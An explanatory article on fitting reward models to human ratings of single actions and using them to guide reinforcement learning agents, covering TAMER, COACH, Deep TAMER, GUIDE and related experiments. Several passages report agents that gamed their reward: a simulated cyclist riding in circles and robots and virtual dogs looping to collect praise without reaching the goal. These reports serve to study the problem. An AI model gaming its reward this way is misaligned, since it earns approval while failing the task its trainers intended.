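# Using learned human-feedback reward models to weight a reinforcement learning policy's actions

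## Policies, human ratings and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. People can help the agent learn by rating its individual actions, either as good or bad or with a number. Nobody can rate everything an agent does, so researchers fit a model to the ratings they have and use it to score the rest. They first did this with agents that balanced poles and played games, and now also do it with language models, where an action is a piece of text. The learned scores can change an agent's behaviour in several ways, and can also mislead it.

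### States, rewards and values

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in a state s, which might be the position of a robot's joints or the current frame of a video game. It takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and pays a task reward, a number that the task itself defines:

r = R(s, a)

In the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, the reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal, so the agent does best by getting there fast. The agent's behaviour is its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state:

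π(a | s) = P(aₜ = a | sₜ = s)

where t counts the steps. Since an action may pay off only much later, the agent has to add up rewards over time. This sum is the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route is better.

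The action value, Q, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Murphy uses a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 at the bottom exit, to show how much these values depend on γ. The agent starts in the middle square and is assumed to act well after its first move. With γ = 0, both moves are worth nothing because neither earns an immediate reward. With γ = 1, both are worth 1 because an agent that moves up can still come back and reach the exit. The values show which move is better only when γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth about 0.73.

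It is often more useful to know how an action compares with what the policy usually does. The advantage measures this by subtracting the policy's average value in the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages in any state average out at zero.

An agent has to learn all this from experience. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, describe the main families of methods. In Q-learning, each step moves the old estimate a little way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

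Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the old estimate of an action's value is 1.0, the reward is 0 and the highest action value in the next state is 0.8. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target is 0.72, and with a learning rate α of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.972. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, without using action values. They make an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it.

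### From values to a choice

The simplest way to use action values is to take the action with the highest value, a = argmaxₐ Q(s, a), which is called the greedy choice. But while the agent is still learning, it may never retry an action it has underestimated. A common fix is to choose an action at random a small share of the time. This treats all actions other than the best one alike, as the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* points out, so the agent explores hopeless actions as often as promising ones.

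A softmax instead gives every action a probability that rises with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Near zero, the softmax becomes greedy; at high temperatures, all actions become about equally likely.

Murphy compares a greedy rule and a softmax on a choice between two actions. With value estimates of 4.90 and 5.10, a greedy rule that explores 10% of the time picks the second action with probability 0.95, while a softmax at temperature 1 picks it with probability 0.55. If the estimates change to 5.05 and 4.95, the probability of picking the first action rises from 0.05 to 0.95 under the greedy rule, but only from 0.45 to 0.53 under the softmax. Adding a small second score to the values therefore changes the softmax probabilities slightly, but either reverses the greedy rule's preference or has no effect on it.

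Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, go ahead or turn right, with learned values Q = (1.0, 0.4, 0.2). A greedy policy always turns left. A softmax policy at temperature 1 gives the three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.275 and 0.225. The probability of turning left rises to more than 99% at temperature 0.1 and falls to 37% at temperature 5, slightly above the 33% it would have if the robot chose uniformly at random. If the Q-values are the true values of the softmax policy at temperature 1, the junction's average value is 0.66, and the actions' advantages are 0.34, −0.26 and −0.46.

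### Why add a person's ratings

Everything so far assumes that the task reward gives the agent useful information, but in many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero for almost every state and action. If a task gives a reward only after one particular sequence of ten choices, with three actions available each time, an agent choosing at random would complete that sequence about once in 59,000 attempts. Until then, it would have nothing to learn from. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge as its recurring example, because the game's very sparse score makes it one of the hardest Atari games to explore.

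Rewards also come late. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes robot tasks that register success only after the arm has reached for an object, grasped it and put it down in the right place. The agent then has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward.

A rating is a person's judgement of a single action, such as seeing straight away that a robot's grasp was bad. The rater does not need the skill to perform the task. Zhang and colleagues compare the rater to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help.

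Knox and Stone built one of the first systems around this idea. Their framework, TAMER, gives a trainer one button for approval and one for disapproval, and treats repeated presses roughly as stronger approval or disapproval. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) names two ways in which a rating differs from a task reward. The rating is delayed only by the trainer's reaction time, about a second, and the trainer gives it with the action's long-run effects already in mind. Knox and Stone therefore treat a rating as closer to an action value than to a reward, though other researchers dispute this interpretation.

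Ratings are also less reliable. People press the wrong button, change their minds or misjudge what an action will lead to. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists the rater's knowledge and exhaustion among the factors that affect a judgement. Consistent with this, Knox and Stone found that agents that learned only from ratings typically improved faster than agents that learned from task reward, but levelled off at a lower standard. The practical case for using both is that ratings help the agent improve quickly at first and task reward helps it improve further.

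For Knox and Stone, only the task reward defines success, and the ratings offer "guidance but not an objective". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers the opposite arrangement, in which people's judgements are the only source of truth about the goal. An error in the ratings does far more harm there, because the agent has no task reward to correct it.

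### Why the ratings need a model

Some methods use each human rating directly, as it comes in. The rating then affects only the actions the person saw, and the help ends when the person stops rating. A rating model removes both limits by learning a function, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the rating a person would give to action a in state s. Most papers call it a reward model, although it predicts a person's judgement rather than the task reward.

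Ĥ takes any state and action as input, so it can generalise from rated actions to similar ones that nobody rated. It also works without the trainer present. Knox and Stone fitted one model to each of two trainers' ratings on the mountain-car problem, froze both models, and used them to guide learning in 40 or more runs of 500 episodes each, too many for a trainer to watch. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a separate model lets researchers test its predictions in isolation before any policy depends on them.

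The plainest use of the model ignores task reward altogether. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) sets out this version of TAMER, in which a rating is −1, 0 or +1 and the agent always takes the action with the highest Ĥ. The harder case is an agent that has both Q and Ĥ and finds that they disagree. Suppose that the rating model at the robot's junction predicts Ĥ = (−0.5, 1.0, 0.0):

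| Action | Learned value Q | Softmax of Q (temperature 1) | Predicted rating Ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| Ahead | 0.4 | 0.275 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.0 |

Turning left has the highest value in the robot's estimates but the lowest predicted rating, while going ahead has the highest predicted rating. Either source could be wrong, and the table does not contain enough information to tell which. The robot may have gone ahead only twice and been unlucky, or the trainer may never have noticed that the way ahead is blocked.

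The two columns also use different units. A mountain-car episode that takes 120 steps has an undiscounted return of −120, while the outputs of Knox and Stone's rating models mostly lay between −2 and 2. Any method that combines the two therefore needs to multiply the learned score by a weight, β, which sets how much a unit of predicted approval counts relative to a unit of reward.

### Language models as agents

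A language model fits the same scheme. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is deterministic because the new token is added to the end of the text: s′ = (s, a). *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formalises reasoning this way, with the maximum number of tokens as the episode length.

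People can rarely say whether a single token was a good choice, so many researchers treat a larger unit as the action. In *Attention as a Compass* (2025), an action is a coherent segment such as a sentence or a paragraph. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), it is the next reasoning step, and the state is the question plus all earlier steps. A model that scores such steps is called a process reward model, and it serves as Ĥ. An algorithm can score every possible next token because the vocabulary is a fixed list, but it cannot list every possible next sentence, so it has to draw a few candidates and compare those.

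Language models usually receive a single task reward, at the end of a response. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) describes this timing as typical, and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) defines its problem with a reward that is nonzero only at the outcome. A 2,000-token solution may therefore receive only one score, for being right or wrong, which leaves much room for scoring the steps in between.

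### Three places for the learned score

An agent can combine Ĥ with its action values or probabilities when it chooses an action, and still learn from task reward alone. It can use Ĥ to scale how far each experience moves the policy's parameters. Or it can add Ĥ to the reward, as R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), and learn its values from the sum.

Najar and Chetouani use a finer classification with four categories, which are reward, value function, policy and decision. A score added to the value function can affect the agent's choice of action, its learning update or both, depending on whether the agent also uses the altered values when it learns.

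If Ĥ affects only the choice of action at the junction, the learned value of turning left still depends on task reward, and a robot that stops using Ĥ goes back to its own estimates. If Ĥ is added to the reward, every left turn reduces the reward by 0.5β, and the penalty spreads backwards into the values of all the states that lead to the junction, so the agent is now learning a different task. Bahrpeyma describes the best-known example of this problem, from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for making progress and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward without reaching the goal.

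Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one form of added reward does not change which policy is best. Their method assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′. Over an episode the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. If the final potential is zero, every route from the same start receives the same total added reward, so the agent gains nothing extra by circling. A predicted rating added at every step does not cancel this way, and an agent can keep collecting it as long as it can return to actions that score well.

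## What a rating of a single action tells the learner

An agent that goes round in circles to collect praise may or may not be making a mistake, depending on what the trainer meant by the praise. Suppose a person watches a robot go straight ahead at a junction and presses the button for "good". The press could be a reward for the robot to collect, a prediction of how well things will turn out, a statement that going ahead was right, or a comment that the robot did better than usual. The learner should respond differently to each meaning, and researchers have built learning algorithms on all four.

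### Four meanings of "good"

Write h(s, a) for the rating a person gives to action a in state s. On the reward reading, h is a reward like any other, and the learner should collect as much of it as possible over time:

Qₕ(s, a) = h(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qₕ(s′, a′)

The learner takes the action with the highest Qₕ, which can be one the trainer dislikes if enough praise follows later. Isbell and colleagues' chat-room agent and Pilarski and colleagues' prosthetic arm both learned this way, with some success. The method assumes that the trainer has arranged the ratings so that the desired behaviour earns the highest total. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, argue that this is too much to expect of a person. If a robot causes a problem and then acts well to limit the damage, the trainer has to make the penalty for the problem larger than the total praise that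 follows.

The value reading takes the rating as an estimate of the action's long-run value:

h(s, a) ≈ Q*(s, a)

Here Q* is the return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. The learner should pick the action with the highest predicted rating, without summing predicted ratings over future steps, as Knox and Stone's TAMER does. This means setting γ to 0 in the formula for Qₕ, which leaves Qₕ = h. The approach assumes that people look ahead when they rate and use one consistent scale, so that a higher rating means a better action.

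On the label reading, the rating only sorts actions into right and wrong:

h(s, a) = +1 if a is a right action in s, and −1 otherwise

Since people make mistakes, Cederborg and colleagues add a probability C that any one rating is correct, and set it at 0.7. The learner should treat ratings as evidence and favour the action that is most probably right. Two positive ratings are stronger evidence than one, but they do not make the action twice as good. Griffith and colleagues interpret ratings this way, and multiply the policy by the probability that each action is right. This interpretation assumes that good actions tend to get good ratings and bad actions bad ones, whatever the learner usually does.

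The advantage reading drops that last assumption. The rating compares the action with the learner's present behaviour:

h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) treat a rating as a judgement of whether an action is better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour under its current policy. The learner should therefore make an action more probable after praise and less probable after criticism, and the ratings should change as its behaviour does. Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the policy directly in proportion to each rating. This approach requires a trainer who has noticed how the learner usually behaves.

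How a rating is interpreted affects where the learned score should be used. A score that represents immediate reward belongs in the reward function, and one that forecasts value can be used alongside the action values. A score treated as a label can multiply the action probabilities, while one treated as an advantage can scale the learning update. Using a score in the wrong place can mislead the agent even if the model predicts every rating perfectly.

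### Walking in circles for praise

The reward reading makes a prediction that simple arithmetic can test. Suppose an agent can step back and forth between two squares, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for each step back. From the same square, the agent could instead enter the goal, which earns a rating of 5 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless circle is worth

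1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

This is more than 5, so an agent that maximises ratings never enters the goal, even though its calculation is correct and the trainer has praised only progress.

The trainer could break the circle by criticising the step back. If that step costs p, the circle is worth (1 − γp)/(1 − γ²), and the penalty needed depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks:

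| Discount factor γ | Value of the circle with no penalty | Penalty p above which the goal is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | none needed |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.91 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, mild criticism of a step back is enough. At 0.99, the trainer has to criticise a step back almost as strongly as they praise a step forward, and a larger reward for reaching the goal helps little unless it is roughly ten times as large.

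People usually rate more leniently than this. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism in total, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game. The remaining trainer gave equal amounts.

### Six experiments on praise and discounting

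Knox and Stone then ran six experiments to find out when this generosity does harm. They began with 19 rating models, each fitted to the ratings one person gave while training the mountain car. They froze the models and used their predictions as the agent's only reward, at 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent learned for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and each repeated roughly the same circuit.

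These trainers had taught an agent that acted on immediate ratings alone, and they might have rated differently if it had looked ahead. The second experiment therefore used live training. Online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. The shortest route took 19 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each worker a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

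Among the 42 workers with usable data, success fell as the discount factor rose. It was significantly lower at a discount factor of 1 than at 0 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Thirty-five of the 42 rating models contained at least one loop with a positive total rating. Even among workers who gave mostly criticism, half created such a loop.

At each discount factor, no robot reached the water if its trainer's ratio of praise to criticism was above a certain level, and that level fell as the discount factor rose. Most trainers of robots with discount factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more criticism than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Some people evidently adapt to a learner that maximises ratings, but these trainers often adapted too little or too late.

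The only change in the third experiment was that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the task, so the robot no longer lost all future praise by succeeding. With 107 usable participants, success no longer depended on the discount factor as long as it was below 1, and the highest share of fully successful robots came at 0.99. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every rating leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer can rate every action more generously without harming what the robot learns to do.

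Looking ahead had a benefit. Knox and Stone took the 19 robots successfully trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and started each from ten different squares off the usual route. Eighteen reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the route, nine of the 19 found a way round, while no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did. The robots trained at 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the water was, as well as which moves the trainer liked, though some may have had more practice in the unusual squares.

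The earlier maze robots recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. The fourth experiment used a robot that concentrated its planning on nearby squares, again at 0.99. In the endless version of the task, it took an average of 272 steps to first find the water, compared with 93 for the robot that planned over the whole maze. Making the task endless brought the weaker planner no clear gain. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again responsible, because unvisited squares started with a value of zero and a little praise made familiar squares look better than anything further away.

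The fifth experiment used the mountain car and its 19 frozen models again. The endless version beat the original at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per episode at 0.99, but performance still worsened steadily above 0.7. The last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. The robot that planned over the whole maze did best in the endless version. In the version with episodes, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one (p = 0.04), probably because it was worse at finding the loops.

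For current applications, Knox and Stone recommend agents that consider only the immediate rating. Such an agent learns what to do but not the goal of the task, so the trainer has to guide every step. Knox and Stone's results are evidence against the reward reading mainly where a task ends at its goal, or where the agent cannot plan over all its states. The results don't help choose between the value and label readings, since both allow the agent to take the action with the highest predicted rating.

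### Whether trainers correct the loop

Trainers might stop praising small steps once they saw a learner exploiting the praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using virtual dogs that had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They first asked 39 people to respond to single moves by 24 different dogs, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Each person also said which combinations of scolding and praise they thought a dog would prefer to no response. By these standards, the responses of 36 of the 39 created a loop that a dog would find worth repeating. A six-step circuit along the path and back through the garden earned a total of +1.20 on average.

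In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that learned from their ratings over ten rounds. Some dogs maximised the total rating, while others treated each rating as evidence about which move was right. People taught the whole task to the dogs that treated ratings as evidence. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, but many walked back and forth on it without entering the house. They were capable of learning the whole task, since a simulated teacher that punished backward steps and rewarded only entering the house could train every kind of learner.

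The human trainers praised the reward-maximising dogs no less for intermediate steps than they praised the others. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with dogs that never moved randomly, in case the randomness had hidden the problem, and again found little sign that trainers cut their praise. This is better evidence against the reward reading than the loops alone, because the trainers could see their method failing and had time to change it.

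Other work supports the idea that people intend ratings as messages. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that only communicates disapproval to work as well as one that leaves the recipient worse off. On the reward reading, a punishment that leaves the recipient no worse off should have no effect.

### The same step, praised and criticised

The value and label readings both assume that the rating of an action does not depend on how the learner has been behaving. None of these experiments tests that assumption, but MacGlashan and colleagues devised a direct test. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green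 squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

Each dog repeated its usual behaviour for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step. The dogs' movements were fixed in advance, and participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The last column of this table adds the advantage of the detour in an invented example, in which crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 8:

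| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating | Advantage of the detour in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (crosses green squares) | 9.8 | 24 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Alright (takes the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Good (takes the shortest route) | −10.8 | −18 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

People tended to praise the step when the dog had behaved badly before it and to criticise it otherwise. Ratings in the bad-dog group differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. If ratings depended only on the state and the action, they would have been about the same in all three groups.

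The advantage changes sign because its second term is an average over what the learner currently does. Call the three actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, from worst to best, and suppose that the dog already acts well in every other state and does not come back to this one. The values of the actions are then fixed, but V(s) still depends on how often the dog takes each action:

A(s, a₂) = Q(s, a₂) − [π(a₁ | s) Q(s, a₁) + π(a₂ | s) Q(s, a₂) + π(a₃ | s) Q(s, a₃)]

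If the dog almost always takes a₁, the bracketed term is close to Q(s, a₁), the lowest value, and the advantage of a₂ is positive. If the dog almost always takes a₃, the term is close to Q(s, a₃), the highest value, and the advantage of a₂ is negative. In the invented example, a dog that takes the shortest route with probability p and otherwise crosses the green squares has an average value of 2 + 6p. The advantage of the detour is then 4 − 6p, which is negative when p is greater than 2/3.

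MacGlashan and colleagues consider this pattern a useful way to teach. A trainer can praise a mediocre action while it is better than what the learner usually does, then criticise the same action once the learner has improved. Praising improvement gives the learner a direction to follow even when it is far from the right behaviour. A fixed value or label cannot represent feedback that changes in this way.

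The ratings still do not fully match the advantage. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has zero advantage, so participants in the middle group should have given ratings near zero. Instead, they gave the most negative ratings of all. They may have been marking the step as wrong, since the instructions asked for the fastest route, or reacting to a dog that had ignored two episodes of training. The study shows that the dog's current behaviour affects ratings, but not that people rate by the advantage alone.

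As a learner comes to take an action every time, V(s) approaches Q(s, a), so praise would shrink to zero if it measured the advantage but stay at +1 if it were a label. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that gradually improved and then performed perfectly for seven rounds. Praise for the correct intermediate steps fell steadily but remained clearly above zero, which matches neither reading exactly. Fatigue could explain some of the decline in studies like this, but not why one group praised the same step that another criticized.

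Another problem with the value reading is that praise can weaken an action when the rating is lower than the model predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid presses of approval, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer pressed the button once. The model had predicted a higher rating, so the single press lowered the estimate for staying still below the estimate for moving, and the robot moved forward. On the label and advantage readings, any praise should strengthen the action.

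### Different trainers, different instructions

People differ widely in how they rate single actions, and averages hide this. When Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by how they had rated the single moves, 15 fell into a group that praised correct moves and criticised incorrect ones, as the label reading assumes. Another 16 rated the dog's position instead, praising any move onto the path, even one away from the house. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal beforehand, so they had not misunderstood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. None of the four readings describes this group well, and an agent that maximised the group's praise could earn it just by pacing up and down the path.

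*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same 39 people, found only one who rated actions the way a reward-maximising learner would need.

Instructions also change what a rating means. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge recorded games of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. After a round with open-ended instructions, half of them were told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man had made no mistake, and the other half that it would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same games, so that they would not recognise them.

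The researchers judged each set of ratings by the average score of an agent that used it while learning over 1,000 games. On the harder of the two boards, the agent scored 354 without ratings and 413 with those from the open-ended round. Ratings from people who believed that silence meant approval raised the score only to 371, so a change in the instructions removed about 70% of the benefit. With the opposite instruction, the score was 410.

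If a rating is read as a label of whether an action is right, "right" should allow for more than one winning strategy. In the same study, a simulated teacher that approved only the moves of one winning strategy produced a score of 372, well below the 413 from human volunteers. It criticised good moves because they belonged to other winning strategies, while the volunteers accepted several strategies. A formula that compares each action with a single best policy would make the same mistake.

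Cederborg and colleagues point to earlier studies in which trainers also used the rating buttons to encourage the learner or to comment on what it might do next, rather than to rate its last action. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a separate button for encouragement, the trainers used the rating button less for that purpose. The ratings then fit the algorithm's assumptions more closely, and the agent performed better. Changing the interface may therefore be easier than finding one formula that covers everything people mean.

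Mixed and changing meanings are a particular problem for a rating model Ĥ(s, a), because it has no input for the learner's current behaviour. If the model learned from equal numbers of ratings from the groups with bad and good dogs, its best single prediction for the shared step would be their average, (9.8 − 10.8)/2 = −0.5. This is near indifference, even though one group tended to praise the step and the other to criticise it. Knox and Stone suggest giving recent ratings more weight, because they expect a trainer's standards to change during a session. This keeps the model closer to the trainer's current view, but the model goes out of date if the trainer leaves and the agent keeps improving.

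## How a per-step reward model is fitted to ratings

Fitting Ĥ is a prediction problem, whatever a trainer means by a rating. The algorithm adjusts the model until the ratings it predicts from states and actions are close to the ones people gave. The ratings make this difficult. When an agent moves fast, the trainer presses the button after the action has passed, so the algorithm has to work out which action the trainer was rating. The same trainer may also rate the same action differently ten minutes later.

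### TAMER, step by step

Knox and Stone introduced their framework in *TAMER* (2008) and extended it to fast-moving tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Their program describes each state and action by a list of numbers, the features f(s, a), and predicts the rating as a weighted sum of them:

Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

The coefficients w all start at zero. The program then repeats a short loop:

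1. It reads the rating h that the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the rating it predicted for the last action, and shifts the coefficients to reduce the error: w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) f(s, a), where α is the learning rate.
3. It reads the new state, predicts a rating for every available action and takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

The program ignores silence, because a silent trainer may be distracted or have stopped rating once the agent was good enough. It also has no separate rule for exploring. If every prediction starts at zero and the trainer criticises an action, its predicted rating falls below zero and the agent tries something else next time. This works only if the trainer recognises bad actions. If the trainer is content with a mediocre action, nothing prompts the agent to try a different one.

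With a small learning rate and only a few minutes of ratings, Ĥ may never reach the values the trainer has in mind. Knox and Stone point out that an agent that takes the highest-scoring action needs only the right order of actions within each state. For methods that add Ĥ to action values, the size of the scores matters too.

### Which action a press was about

In Tetris, Knox and Stone count the final placement of a piece as one action. The agent takes less than one action per second, so a trainer can rate each placement before the next. In the mountain car task, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. A trainer's rating comes roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it, and by then the car has taken several more actions.

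Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single action, and that the only unknown is which one. They describe the trainer's reaction time by a probability density p(x), where x is the delay in seconds. An action that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it receives a credit equal to the probability that the delay falls in that interval:

c = ∫ p(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

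The credits for one press add up to one. For the mountain car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, its credit is spread as in the middle column below. The last column shows how a wider range of delays spreads it further:

| When the action took place (ms before the press) | Credit if delays run from 0.2 to 0.6 s | Credit if delays run from 0.2 to 0.8 s |
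|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | 0 | 0 |
| 150–300 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 300–450 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 450–600 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 600–750 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 750–900 | 0 | 0.08 |

The most recent action gets no credit, since nobody reacts within 150 milliseconds. The program then compares the rating with the average of its predictions, weighted by credit. Suppose it predicted 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2 for the three actions in the middle column, from the latest to the earliest. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 − 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the trainer presses the button for +1, the error is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and features that do not overlap, the three predictions rise by about 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03.

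At least two of these actions get credit the trainer did not intend. Over many presses, these mistakes tend to cancel out if the neighbouring actions vary. If the same actions always occur together, the ratings contain little information for telling them apart.

### Tetris and the mountain car in 2009

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. The Tetris trainers' instructions, which Knox and Stone published separately, set aside about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session.

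By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines. An earlier method that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines by then and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared far more lines, and one cleared more than 580,000 per game, but only after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped rating by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

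The mountain-car experiment compared TAMER agents with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns action values from task reward. TAMER agents did better than a version of Sarsa tuned for quick results. They also did better than a version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, and about the same after that. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than this second version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

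### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

A weighted sum works only if someone has chosen useful features. An agent that receives raw images has tens of thousands of pixel values, and no single pixel is much help in predicting whether an action was good. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

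A large network normally needs far more data than one person can provide. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of their network before collecting any ratings. They let an agent play at random and used the resulting screens to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The compressing half reduced two screens of 160 × 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers, to 100 numbers. They then kept this half fixed and used the ratings to train only a small network on top of it, with about 2,000 parameters and one output for each of the game's four actions.

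Trainers still rated the agent as it played. The loss for one rating and one action is the squared error multiplied by the credit:

ℓ = c · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. At about 20 actions per second, one rating covers 76 actions, and each gets about 1.3% of the credit. Such a wide window may do little harm in Bowling, where only a few actions in each throw matter.

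The formula also changes how credit works. TAMER makes no correction if the credit-weighted average of its predictions equals the rating, whereas Deep TAMER pulls each prediction towards the rating separately. In the mountain-car example, TAMER raised the predictions for the two earlier actions equally because they had equal credit. Deep TAMER's loss would raise the prediction of −0.2 by 1.5 times as much as the prediction of 0.2, because it is further from the rating of +1.

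The program also stored every rating and reused it. People gave a rating about once every 25 steps, while the program updated the model from stored ratings every 10 steps. It therefore made about 14 updates per 100 steps, instead of the 4 it would have made from new ratings alone.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed their trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up outscoring their own trainers. The original TAMER, with five trainers and the same screens, learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed when limited to 15 minutes of training, and published agents that had trained for days scored between 35 and 70 out of 270. These results are strong evidence that a network can learn from roughly 1,000 ratings,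 but they cover only one game with four actions. Each trainer's own score also came from just two games.

### GUIDE: a rating at every step

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had trainers rate by moving a mouse pointer up and down a window, which is less coarse than pressing a button and gave the program a number between −1 and 1 at every step. Because a rating was always available, they could drop the credit calculation and shift all the ratings back by a fixed delay. After trying the tasks themselves, they chose a delay of 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games. Each game's delay was the same for every trainer, although people's reaction times differ.

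The rating model is a network that learns by regression, minimising the distance between the predicted and the actual rating:

L = ‖h − Ĥ(s, a)‖

Zhang and colleagues held back one in five recorded sequences to check that the model was not simply memorising ratings. For the first 10 minutes, the agent learned from the task reward plus the person's ratings. For the next 10 minutes, the model's predicted ratings replaced the person's.

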